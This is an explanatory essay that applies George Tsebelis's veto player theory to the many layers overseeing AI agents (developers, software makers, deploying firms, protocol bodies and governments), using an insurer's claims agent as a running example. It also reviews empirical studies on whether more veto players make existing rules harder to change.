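# Veto players and new limits on AI agents: how layers of oversight entrench or restrain existing rules

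## What is a veto player, and which layers oversee an AI agent?

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a rule can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the concept in the mid-1990s to compare how easily different political systems, such as presidential and parliamentary ones, can change their existing laws. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, predicts that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. AI agents now work under rules from many sources, including the company that trained the model, the company that uses it and several levels of government. If the prediction also holds for AI agents, permissive rules written when agents could do little may stay in force after agents become more capable. Having many rule-makers might also help, since any one of them may be able to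 stop a risky step.

An insurance company might use an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human involvement, to process claims. Suppose a claimant sends a letter in Portuguese that includes their medical history, and the agent's next step is to send it to an outside translation service. Once the agent does so, nobody can reliably recall the letter. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, class sending an external email as irreversible, along with executing a trade or deleting a database. They argue that irreversible acts call for stricter lines of authority than reversible ones, such as drafting the email.

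Several parties have rules that could apply to that letter. The developer trained the model to refuse some requests. The maker of the agent software, the program that turns the model's output into actions, may have added a confirmation box. The insurer has a data policy, and the translation service has terms of use. If the agent reaches the service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, the people who maintain the standard have defined the request's format. State and federal law may apply, and so may EU law for a claimant in Lisbon. Each of these is a layer, meaning a body or piece of software that sets or enforces rules on agents at one level.

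The status quo is the rule that stays in force if nobody agrees on anything new. It is a permissive default if the agent may do whatever no rule forbids. Under such a default, if no layer has a rule against sending claim letters to translators, the letter goes out. Tomašev and colleagues similarly describe current models as complying unless a request triggers a hard violation of their safety filters or system instructions. They worry that a subtly harmful request can pass along a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it.

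Not every default is permissive, though. The insurer may have set up its software to block every outside service not on an approved list. In that case the status quo is a ban, and anyone who must consent to a change can keep the ban in place. Tsebelis takes no general view on whether stability is good. Whether observers like stability depends on whether they like the status quo, which he calls a tautology that people ignore surprisingly often.

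### The consent test

A party is a veto player if a change cannot go ahead without its consent. In Greece, a new law needs parliament's consent. In the United States, it needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the President, unless two-thirds majorities in both chambers override the President's veto.

The British House of Lords can delay a bill but cannot stop it, so Tsebelis leaves it out of this analysis. He does so with some discomfort, because he and Jeannette Money had earlier found bills that died when the Lords delayed them until an election. Delay probably deserves more weight in AI than he gives it here, because the field moves so fast. In his view, a party in an oversized coalition usually counts as a veto player even when the government does not need its votes. It stops counting if it objects to a policy but would rather accept it than cause a crisis. A court counts if it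 interprets the constitution, but not if it only interprets statutes, because legislators can then overrule it.

Whether someone is a veto player can also depend on the procedure. When President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that France's right-wing majority wanted, the majority put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not block.

Auditors and advisers with no power to stop anything are not veto players, though they may be very influential. An auditor who discovers that the insurer's agent leaks medical records may only be able to write a report about it. The same auditor would be a veto player if the insurer needed the auditor's signature to switch the agent on. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen raised a similar worry about a federal bill that would rely on outside verifiers, telling the Washington Examiner that without federal workers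 to pursue it, "it's just words on paper".

Each government contains several veto players. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the catastrophic risks of large AI models, in 2024, after signing 17 other AI bills in the preceding month. New York's RAISE Act, which puts obligations on AI developers, had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision when the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) appeared; it has since become law. In Washington, the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Cato Institute reports that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. A president can do some things without either chamber. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy framework, but the White House followed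 it in March 2026 with recommendations for legislation, which only Congress can pass. States continued to enact their own AI laws throughout this period.

### What each layer can decide alone

An actor is a veto player only with respect to a particular change. The insurer cannot stop Congress from passing a law, but it can prevent anyone from connecting its agent to a translation service. The table therefore gives, for every layer, one decision that the layer can block and one that it cannot.

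| Layer | Can decide alone | Needs others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to refuse certain requests | Put a confirmation box in another company's agent software |
| Maker of the agent software | Ship the software with that box switched on | Keep it on, where customers can switch it off |
| Deploying company | Forbid its agent to contact an outside service | Change what the underlying model refuses |
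| Tool or website provider | Reject a request or close an account | Recognise agents reliably, if their makers do not label the traffic |
| Protocol body | Change the text of the specification | Get the change into products, which software makers build |
| State government | Pass a law for companies operating in the state | Set one rule for the whole country |
| National government (US) | Issue an executive order, as the President did in December 2025 | Override state AI laws by statute, which takes both chambers and normally the President |
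| Supranational body (EU) | Publish guidance on existing law, as the European Commission can | Change the law, which takes the European Parliament and the Council |

The rows for the four kinds of company describe a common division of control, which a contract can change. The protocol body's written rules are public. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance document, Core Maintainers can veto ordinary Maintainers' decisions by majority vote, and Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. Amending the document requires a proposal from a Lead Maintainer and approval from both two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and LF Projects, LLC, the project's parent legal entity. LF Projects is therefore a veto player over changes to the protocol's governance, while the maintainers handle ordinary decisions on the specification. No single Core Maintainer is a veto player over either kind of decision.

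The number of layers can differ from the number of veto players. In an April update, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Den Delimarsky, who works at the model developer Anthropic, had become a Lead Maintainer. Membership belongs to the person, and no company has a reserved seat. But an employee of one layer now holds a veto in another, so the two should not be treated as wholly independent.

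### Changing a rule and permitting an action

People use the word "veto" both for refusing to change a rule and for refusing to permit an action. Under a permissive default, refusing to change the rule leaves agents free to act. If the insurer asks the software maker to block all medical data from leaving the system and the software maker declines, letters keep going out. Refusing to permit an action, however, stops the agent from taking it. If the agent asks an employee to approve one letter and the employee clicks "no", that letter isn't sent.

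Tsebelis's theory concerns changes to rules. Whether an agent may take a particular action depends on how the system's designers chose to combine the layers' decisions. One common choice is deny-overrides, under which a single refusal outweighs any number of approvals. Each extra layer then adds a chance to stop an action, but it may also add a party that must consent before the rules can be made stricter. Much of the disagreement about layered oversight probably comes from looking at only one of these effects.

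*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed design for an economy of autonomous agents, deliberately separates the power to refuse an action from the power to change the rules. Humans set what the design calls constitutional parameters, such as the minimum stake an agent must put up or the threshold at which the system freezes suspect work. Agents set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds for particular tasks, but have no say over the rules the system uses to evaluate them. If the humans fail to react to a warning, software halts the suspect work anyway, though only humans can change the threshold that triggers the halt.

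The two powers also differ in how much effort they take. A veto player can usually preserve a rule by doing nothing, but someone who hopes to stop an action has to notice it in time, unless the software waits for an answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defines meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. It also notes that agents may act at superhuman speed and that some actions may be impossible to undo. The right to reject the insurer's letter is of little use if the employee sees the request an hour after the letter has gone.

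### Two kinds of status quo bias

Existing rules can persist for institutional reasons or for psychological ones, and the phrase "status quo bias" covers both.

In the institutional case, everyone involved may dislike the current rule and still find no replacement that every veto player prefers to it (Tsebelis calls the set of such replacements the winset). LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* gives the example of a new federal moratorium on state AI laws. To pass one through the normal legislative process, Republicans would have needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority of the Senate can block a bill. LawAI thought the most likely outcome was that nothing would happen. Stalemate in this case protects the states' power to set limits on AI, so it does not always favour permissiveness.

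Psychological status quo bias, which researchers have studied in experiments, is a preference for something because one already has it. Suppose the insurer's IT manager could switch on the confirmation box in a minute without anyone's permission, but leaves it off because it came that way. No veto player blocks the change, so adding or removing layers of oversight would not change the manager's choice, though a different default setting might. The two kinds of status quo bias can compound, since veto players may also come to prefer the rule they are used to.

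An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) uses "vetocracy" to describe a system in which competitors, neighbours, slow agencies and litigious groups can each stop a beneficial project. It distinguishes this from red tape, meaning rules that regulate conduct and should be judged on their merits. The distinction is useful, but the essay is mostly about blocked projects, such as new homes in San Francisco. In the terms above, blocking a project is a refusal to permit an action, which does not by itself show that the underlying rules are hard to change.

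### Applications to AI so far

The most direct application is an appendix of less than a page in Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). It treats the American debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without human control, as a game among three veto players: employees, the management of AI organisations, and the government. In his account, the status quo was that AI researchers generally did not work on such weapons. The government and some managers wanted to change that, but a significant group of employees disagreed. Belfield suggested that managers and officials had thought they were the only two players and were unprepared for a third. He attributed the employees' success to how far their position was from the other players' positions and how united they were.

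Google dropped out of Project Maven, an AI project for the US Department of Defense, in 2018, after 3,000 employees had signed an open letter against it. It is not clear whether the employees pass the consent test. They had no voting procedure, and management could in principle have gone ahead with whichever staff were willing. Their consent was necessary only as long as replacements were scarce. Belfield expected the supply of AI talent to grow, though the effect on employees' bargaining power would depend on demand. Maven also fits the model awkwardly because the employees helped end an existing arrangement by opposing its renewal, rather than blocking a new one.

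*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the vocabulary of vetoes without the theory, and does not cite Tsebelis. It proposes a formal veto over military uses of AI research and maps "veto points" such as the acceptance of a defence grant. In a small model in its appendix, the enforceable share of responsibility in a chain of n actors is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates. With the default values, α = 0.95 and six actors, the share is about 13 per cent. A binding veto raises it to 100 per cent, but only by assumption, so the result illustrates the proposal but is not evidence for it. The proposed veto is a power to refuse actions, but to create it, universities, funders and conferences would have to change their rules, which raises the usual problem of getting consent from everyone who can block a change.

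*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is closer to Tsebelis's subject. It discusses whether each state should hold a veto over changes to the rules that AI chips enforce in hardware. One option is to let any k of n parties approve a change, with k smaller than n, so that no single state is a veto player. Another is to keep each state's veto, on the ground that AI development with global consequences should have the consent of all major stakeholders. The proposal includes a stricter baseline ruleset that takes over when the current one expires, so a failure to agree would reduce what is permitted, the opposite of what happens under a permissive default.

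The word "veto" is often used more loosely. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against giving company executives "veto power" over efforts to shut down their own work, which is a claim about who should hold a veto. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, calls the political economy of AI rules an overlooked area. The gap seems even larger for veto players, since no published work appears to apply Tsebelis's theory to the layered oversight of AI agents. His results concern parliaments, presidents and parties, so extending them to the insurer's agent is an inference.

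## Why do more veto players make existing rules harder to change?

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, makes a geometric argument that applies to any group of players who must all agree. It uses only the rule already in force and each player's ideal point, which is the rule that player would choose alone. Tsebelis assumes that a player prefers whichever of two rules is nearer to its ideal point, regardless of which side it lies on, so a player whose ideal point is 30 dislikes 25 and 35 equally. He admits that real legislators may care whether a budget comes out above or below what they wanted, but he thinks that including this would complicate the presentation without affecting the logic.

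The theory assumes that a veto player agrees to a proposal if it is closer to the player's ideal point than the current rule is. A new veto player can remove proposals from the winset, the set of proposals that every veto player agrees to, but cannot add any, so the winset either shrinks or stays the same. This proves Tsebelis's first proposition, that policy stability does not decrease as the number of veto players increases. The proposition allows for new players who make no difference, so adding a veto player does not always make rules harder to change. Much of the theory is about identifying which new players matter.

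### Three players and a rule at 20

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly a rule limits what claims agents, such as the insurer's, may send to outside services. At 0 they may send anything, and at 100 they may send nothing. The rule now stands at 20. The platform that hosts the agents wants 30, the model's developer wants 40 and the government wants 70. They are negotiating a shared standard that takes effect only if all three sign. The numbers in this example and its variations below are invented, and real layers of oversight rarely negotiate this neatly.

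The platform's ideal point is 30, which is 10 above today's rule, so it prefers any rule between 20 and 40 to today's. In general, a player with ideal point p prefers every rule between s and 2p − s to the current rule s. At exactly 2p − s the player is indifferent, and the example assumes it then keeps the current rule.

| Player | Ideal point | Rules it prefers to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 30 | Between 20 and 40 |
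| Developer | 40 | Between 20 and 60 |
| Government | 70 | Anything above 20 (the formula gives 120, beyond the end of the scale) |

All three want a stricter rule than today's, but only rules between 20 and 40 can pass. The platform sets this limit because it wants the least change.

The platform's position also determines what happens when opinions shift. Suppose a leak of medical records alarms the government so much that it now wants 95. The winset is still 20 to 40, because the platform has not moved. If the leak instead moves the platform from 30 to 35, rules up to 50 can pass. Tsebelis describes a similar case with three players, where one player changes its position but the rule stays the same because there is still no alternative that all three prefer. A small change in one player's views may therefore affect the rule more than a large change in another's.

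### Adding a fourth player

Now suppose the translation service, a tool provider, must also sign. Its ideal point is 10, which is looser than today's rule of 20, so it prefers rules between 0 and 20 to the current one. The other three players prefer only rules above 20. No change can pass, so the rule stays at 20 even though three of the four players want to tighten it.

If the translation service's ideal point is 50 instead, it prefers rules between 20 and 80. The winset stays at 20 to 40 after it joins, because it likes every rule that the platform likes. The other players have absorbed the translation service, meaning that it has a veto but no reason to use it.

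This always happens to a player in the middle. A player prefers a proposal above 20 to 20 itself if their ideal point is above the halfway mark between the two. If the platform and the government both prefer the proposal, their ideal points are both above that mark, so the ideal point of anyone between them is too. Tsebelis proves the same result for rules that vary in several respects at once, with a plane in place of the halfway mark. He uses it to explain why the French president's signature on ordinances matters only in some periods. A president from the parliamentary majority has the same formal power to refuse as Mitterrand had, but the majority absorbs him.

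The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to how hard a rule is to change. Adding ten players between 30 and 70 would not change the result in the example, but two players, at 10 and 70, are enough to prevent any change to a rule at 20. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, warns that counting veto players may mislead, because the others may absorb a large proportion of them, and he recommends looking at their relative positions. A long list of oversight layers for AI agents thus shows little on its own about how hard the rules are to change. Five companies with much the same commercial interests may add no more stability than one.

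A single outlier, by contrast, can stop all change, depending on which side of the current rule it is on. The translation service, at 10, blocks every tightening because it is on the permissive side of the current rule at 20. An outlier at 95 would not block any change the platform accepts, although it would make a strict rule harder to loosen later.

Some players fall between absorption and complete deadlock, allowing only very small changes. If the translation service's ideal point is 22, the winset runs from 20 to 24. Tsebelis gives several reasons for treating a small winset as a sign of stability, and they apply here. Any change will be slight, and it may not happen at all, because renegotiating a standard and updating software cost money and few organisations would do so for four points. Outside constraints may also rule out the remaining options. If another law required at least 35,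 the original winset of 20 to 40 would still contain rules that comply, but a winset of 20 to 24 would not.

### Rules that nobody can move

The winset depends on where the rule is now. The core is the set of rules that nobody could change if they were in force. Tsebelis (2025), in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, defines the core of a constitution as the provisions that nobody can amend, given the amendment rules and the players' preferences. The same idea applies to any rule. With the platform at 30 and the government at 70, the core runs from 30 to 70. If the rule were at 50, the platform would refuse any tightening and the government would refuse any loosening. A rule at 20 is outside the core, which is why the three original players can change it.

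If the translation service joins with an ideal point of 10, the core grows from 30–70 to 10–70 and now includes the rule at 20. If it joins with an ideal point of 50, the core stays at 30–70.

A successful reform may also be the last one for some time. If the three original players tighten the rule from 20 to 35, they move it into the core. The developer and the government would still prefer a tighter rule, but the platform would refuse. The rule then cannot change again until a veto player's preferences change or the list of veto players does. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to tighten a rule through a series of small agreements.

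Tsebelis finds that the core never shrinks when another actor's consent is required, and never grows when an alternative way to change the rule is added. If the developer and the government could also adopt the standard without the platform, the core would shrink to 40–70, and rules up to 60 could pass. The French majority used an alternative route of this kind when it switched from ordinances to ordinary laws.

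Greater distance between players widens the core, but it does not by itself determine the winset for a particular rule. Two players at 25 and 30 can move a rule at 20 no further than just under 30. Two players at 60 and 100 are much further apart, but they could move it almost anywhere above 20 because both are far from the current rule and on the same side of it. Tsebelis therefore considers the position of the status quo as well as the players' preferences. When the status quo is hard to locate, as with a law that replaces parts of several older ones, he predicts only what will happen "on the average" across its possible positions.

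### Who makes the proposal

The winset gives the range of possible results, but which one the players choose depends on who makes the proposal. This player, called the agenda setter, makes a proposal that the others can only accept or reject, so it will propose the result it likes best in the winset.

If the platform sets the agenda in the three-player example, it proposes 30, its own ideal point. The developer and the government accept because 30 is closer to their ideal points than 20 is. If the government sets the agenda, it proposes a rule just under 40, the strictest the platform will accept. The developer would propose the same rule, since its ideal point of 40 is just out of reach. The rule is therefore about ten points stricter when the government or the developer sets the agenda than when the platform does. Both results are inside the core, so the difference is likely to last.

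Agenda power shrinks along with the winset. With the translation service at 22, the platform, the developer and the government would all propose a rule just under 24, and the translation service would propose 22. With the translation service at 10, it makes no difference who proposes. Tsebelis generalises that the more stable policy is, the less power the agenda setter has. He also cites Livy's history of Rome to illustrate the difference between holding a veto and controlling the proposal. Livy wrote that the tribunes of the plebs were becoming objects of contempt because they could only protest with their veto while the other party held executive power.

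Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems Congress has the upper hand in legislation, because it writes the bill that the president must accept or veto. In parliamentary systems the government writes most bills, so it has the advantage over parliament. The names of the two systems suggest the reverse. A textbook chapter also called *Veto Players* (2013), in *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, likewise argues that predicting which policy will result, and not just how likely change is, requires knowing who proposes (the agenda setter) and who responds.

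In AI, the agenda setter is probably often whoever drafts the technical text. A developer is in roughly this position when it offers business customers standard terms that they can sign or refuse but not edit. This comparison is inferred from the model, and it doesn't hold when a large customer can negotiate.

### More than one issue at a time

Rules usually differ in more than their strictness. When they differ on two issues, each player's ideal point lies on a plane, and the player prefers any rule inside the circle that is centered on that point and passes through the status quo. The winset is the area where all the circles overlap. Three players who must all agree cannot change a rule that lies inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. Adding a fourth player whose ideal point is inside that triangle does not make rules any harder to change.

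A second issue can sometimes break a deadlock. Suppose the players also negotiate what share of compliance costs the government pays, on another scale from 0 to 100, and it now pays nothing. The translation service wants strictness of 10 and government support of 40, while the government wants 70 and 30. A proposed package would raise strictness from 20 to 25 and support from 0 to 20. The translation service is now about 41 points from its ideal point, and the package would reduce that to 25. The government's distance would fall from about 58 to 46. If the platform and the developer also want support of 40, they gain too. The translation service therefore accepts a stricter rule that it would have vetoed if strictness were the only issue.

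The model handles this package because both issues are part of the same negotiation, but it does not handle promises about unrelated matters. Tsebelis excludes cases where a player gives way in return for a promise that it will decide some other issue. He does not deny that such deals happen, but argues that allowing for them would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. The exclusion is reasonable for a theorist, but it leaves out a good deal of ordinary bargaining. For example, a platform that depends on a developer for its models could plausibly agree to a rule it dislikes in return for better prices, and the winset would not show this.

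### Committees and majorities

So far each player has had a single ideal point. Parliaments, standards committees and company boards have members who disagree and decide by vote.

A committee with an odd number of members that decides a single issue by simple majority behaves like its middle member. If the five members of a standards committee want 15, 25, 45, 50 and 90, and the rule is now at 20, three votes are enough to change it. The members at 45, 50 and 90 all support any tightening up to 70, and a single player at 45 would accept the same range. *Veto Games*, which analyses a president and a legislature on a single line, uses a similar shortcut and needs only two or three "pivotal" members of Congress, however many seats there are. It also notes that, in this simplified model, a veto that a simple majority can override is the same as no veto.

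With several issues, a group usually has no middle member. Under simple majority rule the core is then typically empty, meaning that for any rule some majority prefers an alternative. Tsebelis credits Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller's 1987 article *The Core of the Constitution* with the first coherent analysis of most of these questions. But their work relies on a core, so he builds on the winset, which does not require one.

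Tsebelis borrows a construction called the yolk to treat a committee as approximately one player. Some lines have a majority of the members on them or to one side, and also a majority on them or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all such lines. If the yolk has centre C and radius r, and the status quo is at distance d from C, then every rule the committee could adopt lies within a circle around C with radius d + 2r.

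A single person at C would accept rules up to a distance d from C. The extra 2r allows for the different majorities that a divided committee can form. If d is 20 and r is 2, the committee cannot adopt a rule more than 24 from C. The circle is an outer limit, and some rules inside it would have no majority support. The yolk is usually small and on average shrinks as the number of members with distinct positions grows, so a legislature of several hundred people acts almost like one person.

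A united veto player makes change harder because its yolk is small. If a body's members agree closely, r is near zero and the body has almost no extra room. If they are scattered, somebody may be able to assemble a majority for a rule that the typical member dislikes. Tsebelis uses this to interpret American health policy. If the House, the Senate and the President were three individuals, they could not change a status quo that lay inside the triangle they form. Because two of the three are large voting bodies, small changes may still be possible. In his view, this explains why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed but modest changes could follow. The example only illustrates the argument, since he notes that even small changes might have been impossible.

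The examples so far assume that any simple majority can change the rule. If the five-member committee needs four votes, the member at 25 becomes decisive, and the committee can only tighten the rule to just under 30. If it needs all five, the member at 15 votes no and the rule stays as it is.

Agreement within the group now has the opposite effect. If the member at 25 moves to 40, closer to the middle, a committee that needs four votes can tighten the rule to just under 60 instead of 30. Tsebelis finds that, for qualified majorities in general, the winset is larger when the decisive voter is closer to the centre of the group. Internal division can therefore make a body more or less able to change its rules, depending on how many votes a change requires. Anyone applying the theory to a standards body would first need to check its voting procedure.

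The real threshold may also be higher than the written one. Suppose a body requires support from more than half of all its members. If a share a of them is absent or abstains, a motion needs more than ½ ÷ (1 − a) of the votes cast. That is two-thirds with a quarter of the members away, three-quarters with a third away, and nearly all with almost half away. Tsebelis reports that the leaders of the European Parliament moved votes to Wednesdays and campaigned against absenteeism for this reason. A member who always votes no has a similar effect. A motion that needs four votes out of six then needs four of the remaining five.

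A fixed coalition is harder to satisfy than a committee in which any majority can form. If the members at 25, 45 and 50 agree to vote only as a group, each becomes a veto player, and the committee that could have moved up to 70 by simple majority can now move only to just under 30. The European Union did the reverse in 1987, when the Single European Act replaced unanimity among governments with qualified majorities for many decisions. This made the Council of Ministers a single collective veto player, where previously every government had been one.

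High thresholds can also keep a rule in place through large changes of opinion. Tsebelis gives an example with seven legislators on a line. If a change needs five votes, the core runs from the third legislator to the fifth, and if it needs six, from the second to the sixth. He then moves three legislators further to the right than anyone had been before and leaves the first two where they were. Only a small part of the old core becomes open to change under the five-vote threshold, and none does under the six-vote threshold, because the second legislator has not moved and the others need that vote.

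### Possible change and desirable change

A large winset allows change but does not cause it. A government with a single veto player can rewrite a rule quickly, or keep it for decades because it likes the rule. The theory makes a firmer prediction when there are many veto players who stand far apart, in which case significant change should be rare. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, makes the same point about constitutions, arguing that easy amendment rules are necessary but not sufficient for significant amendments. A permissive rule that survives for years therefore doesn't prove that veto players are protecting it, since perhaps nobody with the power to change it wanted to.

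An analyst also has to know what the players want. Ganghof (2003), a critical review of veto player research, separates quantitative studies that assume the players' preferences from those that try to measure them. With AI agents, assuming preferences would be easier but risky. A company's public statements about regulation may differ from what it would agree to, and in the example above, moving the translation service from 10 to 50 changed the result from complete deadlock to no obstacle.

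Tsebelis is neutral about whether stability is desirable and gives examples on both sides. The ability to change things quickly is valuable when the status quo is bad, as in the French ancien régime or apartheid South Africa, or when an outside shock disrupts something that was working. Stability is preferable when the status quo is worth protecting, as with established civil rights, or when the shock is welcome, such as a rise in the oil price for an oil exporter.

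In the theory, veto players can entrench strict rules as well as permissive ones. With the original three players, a strict rule at 65 would be as stuck as a permissive one at 35, because the government would refuse to loosen it. Tsebelis similarly expects countries with many veto players to keep running whatever deficits they already have, high or low. He adds that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", since the current rule does not always continue when the players fail to agree. If a rule expires unless everyone renews it, the players compare each proposal with whatever would replace the expired rule.

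## Do governments with more veto players change their rules less?

Some governments with more veto players do change their rules less. The evidence is clearest for coalition governments that need every member party's votes, and much weaker elsewhere. The theory is awkward to test because it concerns significant changes, while most legislation is minor, so researchers have to decide which laws are significant before counting them.

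Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, studied laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. (His summary a year later gives the number as sixteen.) He found them in NATLEX, the International Labour Organization's database of labour law, and in an encyclopedia of labour law by Roger Blanpain. He counted as veto players the parties in government, any president with a veto, and any upper house with a veto and a different party make-up from the lower house. He measured the distance between veto players as the gap between the two most extreme, because on a single scale the players between them will accept any change that both extremes accept.

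Tsebelis found that governments with a wider gap produced fewer significant laws, even after he controlled for how long each government lasted and how far its position was from its predecessor's. But his dataset was small. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, count 75 significant laws in it, or five per country over the whole period. They also note that when Tsebelis analysed types of government separately, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left.

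### A larger count of reforms

Angelova and colleagues then ran a much bigger test. They went through more than 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, and recorded each concrete measure that changed a national government's social, labour, economic or tax policy. A five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit counted as one measure, but a report that the government had "started to fight" unemployment did not, because it named no policy instrument. They found about 5,600 measures in thirteen countries over twenty years, or roughly 18 per country per year.

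Across all governments, the distance between the extreme parties had no detectable effect. But governments introduced about a quarter more measures in years when the economy shrank, and they were also more active when their positions were far from those of previous governments.

The theory did much better for minimal winning cabinets. The predicted number of measures fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance between the extreme parties rose from its lowest to its highest value. Among minority governments and oversized coalitions, greater distance was associated with slightly more measures, but the estimate was so uncertain that the effect could easily be zero.

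Curini and Zucchini argue that the usual method miscounts the veto players in oversized coalitions and minority governments. An oversized coalition can pass a law without the votes of one of its members, and a small party with no better alternative may not dare to resign over it. A minority government needs votes from an opposition party, which the usual method leaves out. When Curini and Zucchini counted the opposition parties that supported minority governments, their model performed considerably better.

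This is evidence against Tsebelis's assumption that surplus coalition parties usually count. It also suggests that a party with a formal role in overseeing an AI agent is not necessarily a veto player, and that some parties whose consent matters may have no formal role. However, the study counts measures without weighing them, so a government that passes one sweeping reform looks less active than one that passes five modest ones. This is a weakness because the theory is mainly about how far a rule can move.

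Other tests have had mixed results. In *Constraining Ministerial Power*, Becher (2009) argues that veto players limit how far ministers can move labour-market policy towards their own party's goals. Angelova and colleagues report that his analysis of 20 democracies supports this. They also describe a study of Ireland that found only a marginal effect on significant bills, and one by Boockmann that found no support for the theory in the ratification of 52 international labour conventions.

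Scholars have disputed whether strict amendment rules reduce the number of constitutional amendments. Tsebelis attributes the dispute to poor measures and the wrong statistical method. If easy rules permit change without causing it, amendment rates should vary widely among countries with easy rules and be low in all countries with strict ones. A standard regression estimates only how the average changes, so he used a model that also estimates the spread. He reports that data from 94 democracies fit the prediction.

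### Deficits and inflation

Tsebelis expects veto players to preserve whatever fiscal pattern a country already has. On a rival account, a country with many veto players might govern badly, because each party in a large coalition protects its own spending and leaves the others to economise. More players should then mean larger deficits everywhere.

Robert Franzese's 1996 dissertation examined budget deficits in rich countries. As Tsebelis summarises it, countries with many veto players kept the same pattern of deficits, high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Countries with single-party governments could change theirs, running high or low deficits regardless of how much debt they had. Switzerland, which has many veto players but borrows little, is hard to reconcile with the rival account that more veto players lead to larger deficits.

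Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern in inflation across 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federal states tended to lock in low inflation if they were rich and high inflation if they were poorer. He suggests that federalism made existing monetary arrangements hard to change. In his account, many of the rich federations had taken monetary policy out of day-to-day politics in the early post-war years, while politicians in many of the poorer ones still controlled the money supply.

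These two results are the most useful for separating entrenchment from dysfunction, but deficits and inflation are outcomes that can change while every rule stays the same. Rich countries also tend to have lower inflation for other reasons, so Treisman's pattern is informative only in comparison with unitary states at similar income levels.

### Divided government in the United States

The best-known contrary evidence comes from David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991), which found that about as many major laws passed when the parties shared control as when one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. If distance between veto players makes change harder, divided government should have produced fewer.

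Tsebelis argues that the Senate filibuster makes unified and divided government more alike than they look. Ending a filibuster usually takes 60 of 100 votes, so a party with 55 senators still needs five from the other side. The minority party can block ordinary legislation in both cases, and most laws that pass are ones both parties can accept. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws faced the same obstacle.

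The reply is persuasive up to a point, but if party control barely changes who must agree, Mayhew's comparison is a weak test of the theory, and a positive result would have been weak support too. The result also depends on what counts as a major law. William Howell and colleagues later sorted federal laws by importance and found that divided government reduced landmark legislation by about 30 per cent, had no substantive effect on the tier below, and was associated with more trivial laws.

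### Are the veto players easy to count?

The filibuster reply illustrates a problem throughout this literature, which is that analysts who find more or less change than expected can often explain it by identifying a different set of veto players. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, gives the example of a British pension reform in which the government made significant concessions to its opponents, even though it was supposed to be a single powerful player. Giuliano Bonoli's study preserved the veto player explanation by splitting the British executive into several players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may have made concessions simply because they had learned more about how the reform would hurt them at the next election.

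Preferences cause a similar problem because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers infer them from behaviour, often the same behaviour they want to explain. Saying that a party blocked a bill because it opposed the bill is circular if the block is the only evidence of its opposition.

Statistical studies are more disciplined, but they also leave researchers room for choice. Ganghof found indices that include anywhere from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently. With so many available, he thinks at least one is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher is studying. One index of constitutional obstacles to welfare spending gives strong federalism and strong second chambers twice the weight of a presidential system. Ganghof finds no clear theoretical reason for this weighting, which raises the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries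 that best support the argument made with the index.

Ganghof is less critical of Tsebelis, who sets out rules for counting players in advance and tries to measure what they want. But he notes that Tsebelis's analysis depends heavily on assuming that players don't trade favours and that they care equally about every issue. Overall, he judges the approach favourably and thinks it has improved the understanding of institutions. He argues that researchers should spend less effort showing that vetoes matter and more on justifying whom they count and what they assume those players want.

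### When vetoes help reform

Ganghof cites Joel Hellman's finding that post-communist countries with more parties in government reformed their economies more substantially, the opposite of what a simple reading of veto player theory predicts.

Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky later proposed an explanation, that veto players can obstruct the people who profit from partial reform. Suppose a government lets traders sell oil abroad at world prices but keeps the domestic price low. Anyone with access to cheap domestic oil can make a large profit by exporting it, and would much rather the reform stopped there. The traders need to win over only one person if that person decides alone, but when several must agree, any of them can reject the partial reform and hold out for the full one.

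This is compatible with the geometry, because veto players can block the half-measure like any other change. But once the half-measure is law, it becomes the status quo, and the traders need only one friendly veto player to keep it. The same would apply to an exemption in a standard for AI agents. A translation company that wanted its service exempt from a confirmation requirement would have to persuade every signatory during drafting, but afterwards it would need only one of them to keep the exemption.

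### Courts and officials fill the gap

Tsebelis argues that courts have more freedom to interpret existing laws when legislators cannot agree on new ones, because legislators can overrule a court's reading of a statute only if every veto player prefers something else.

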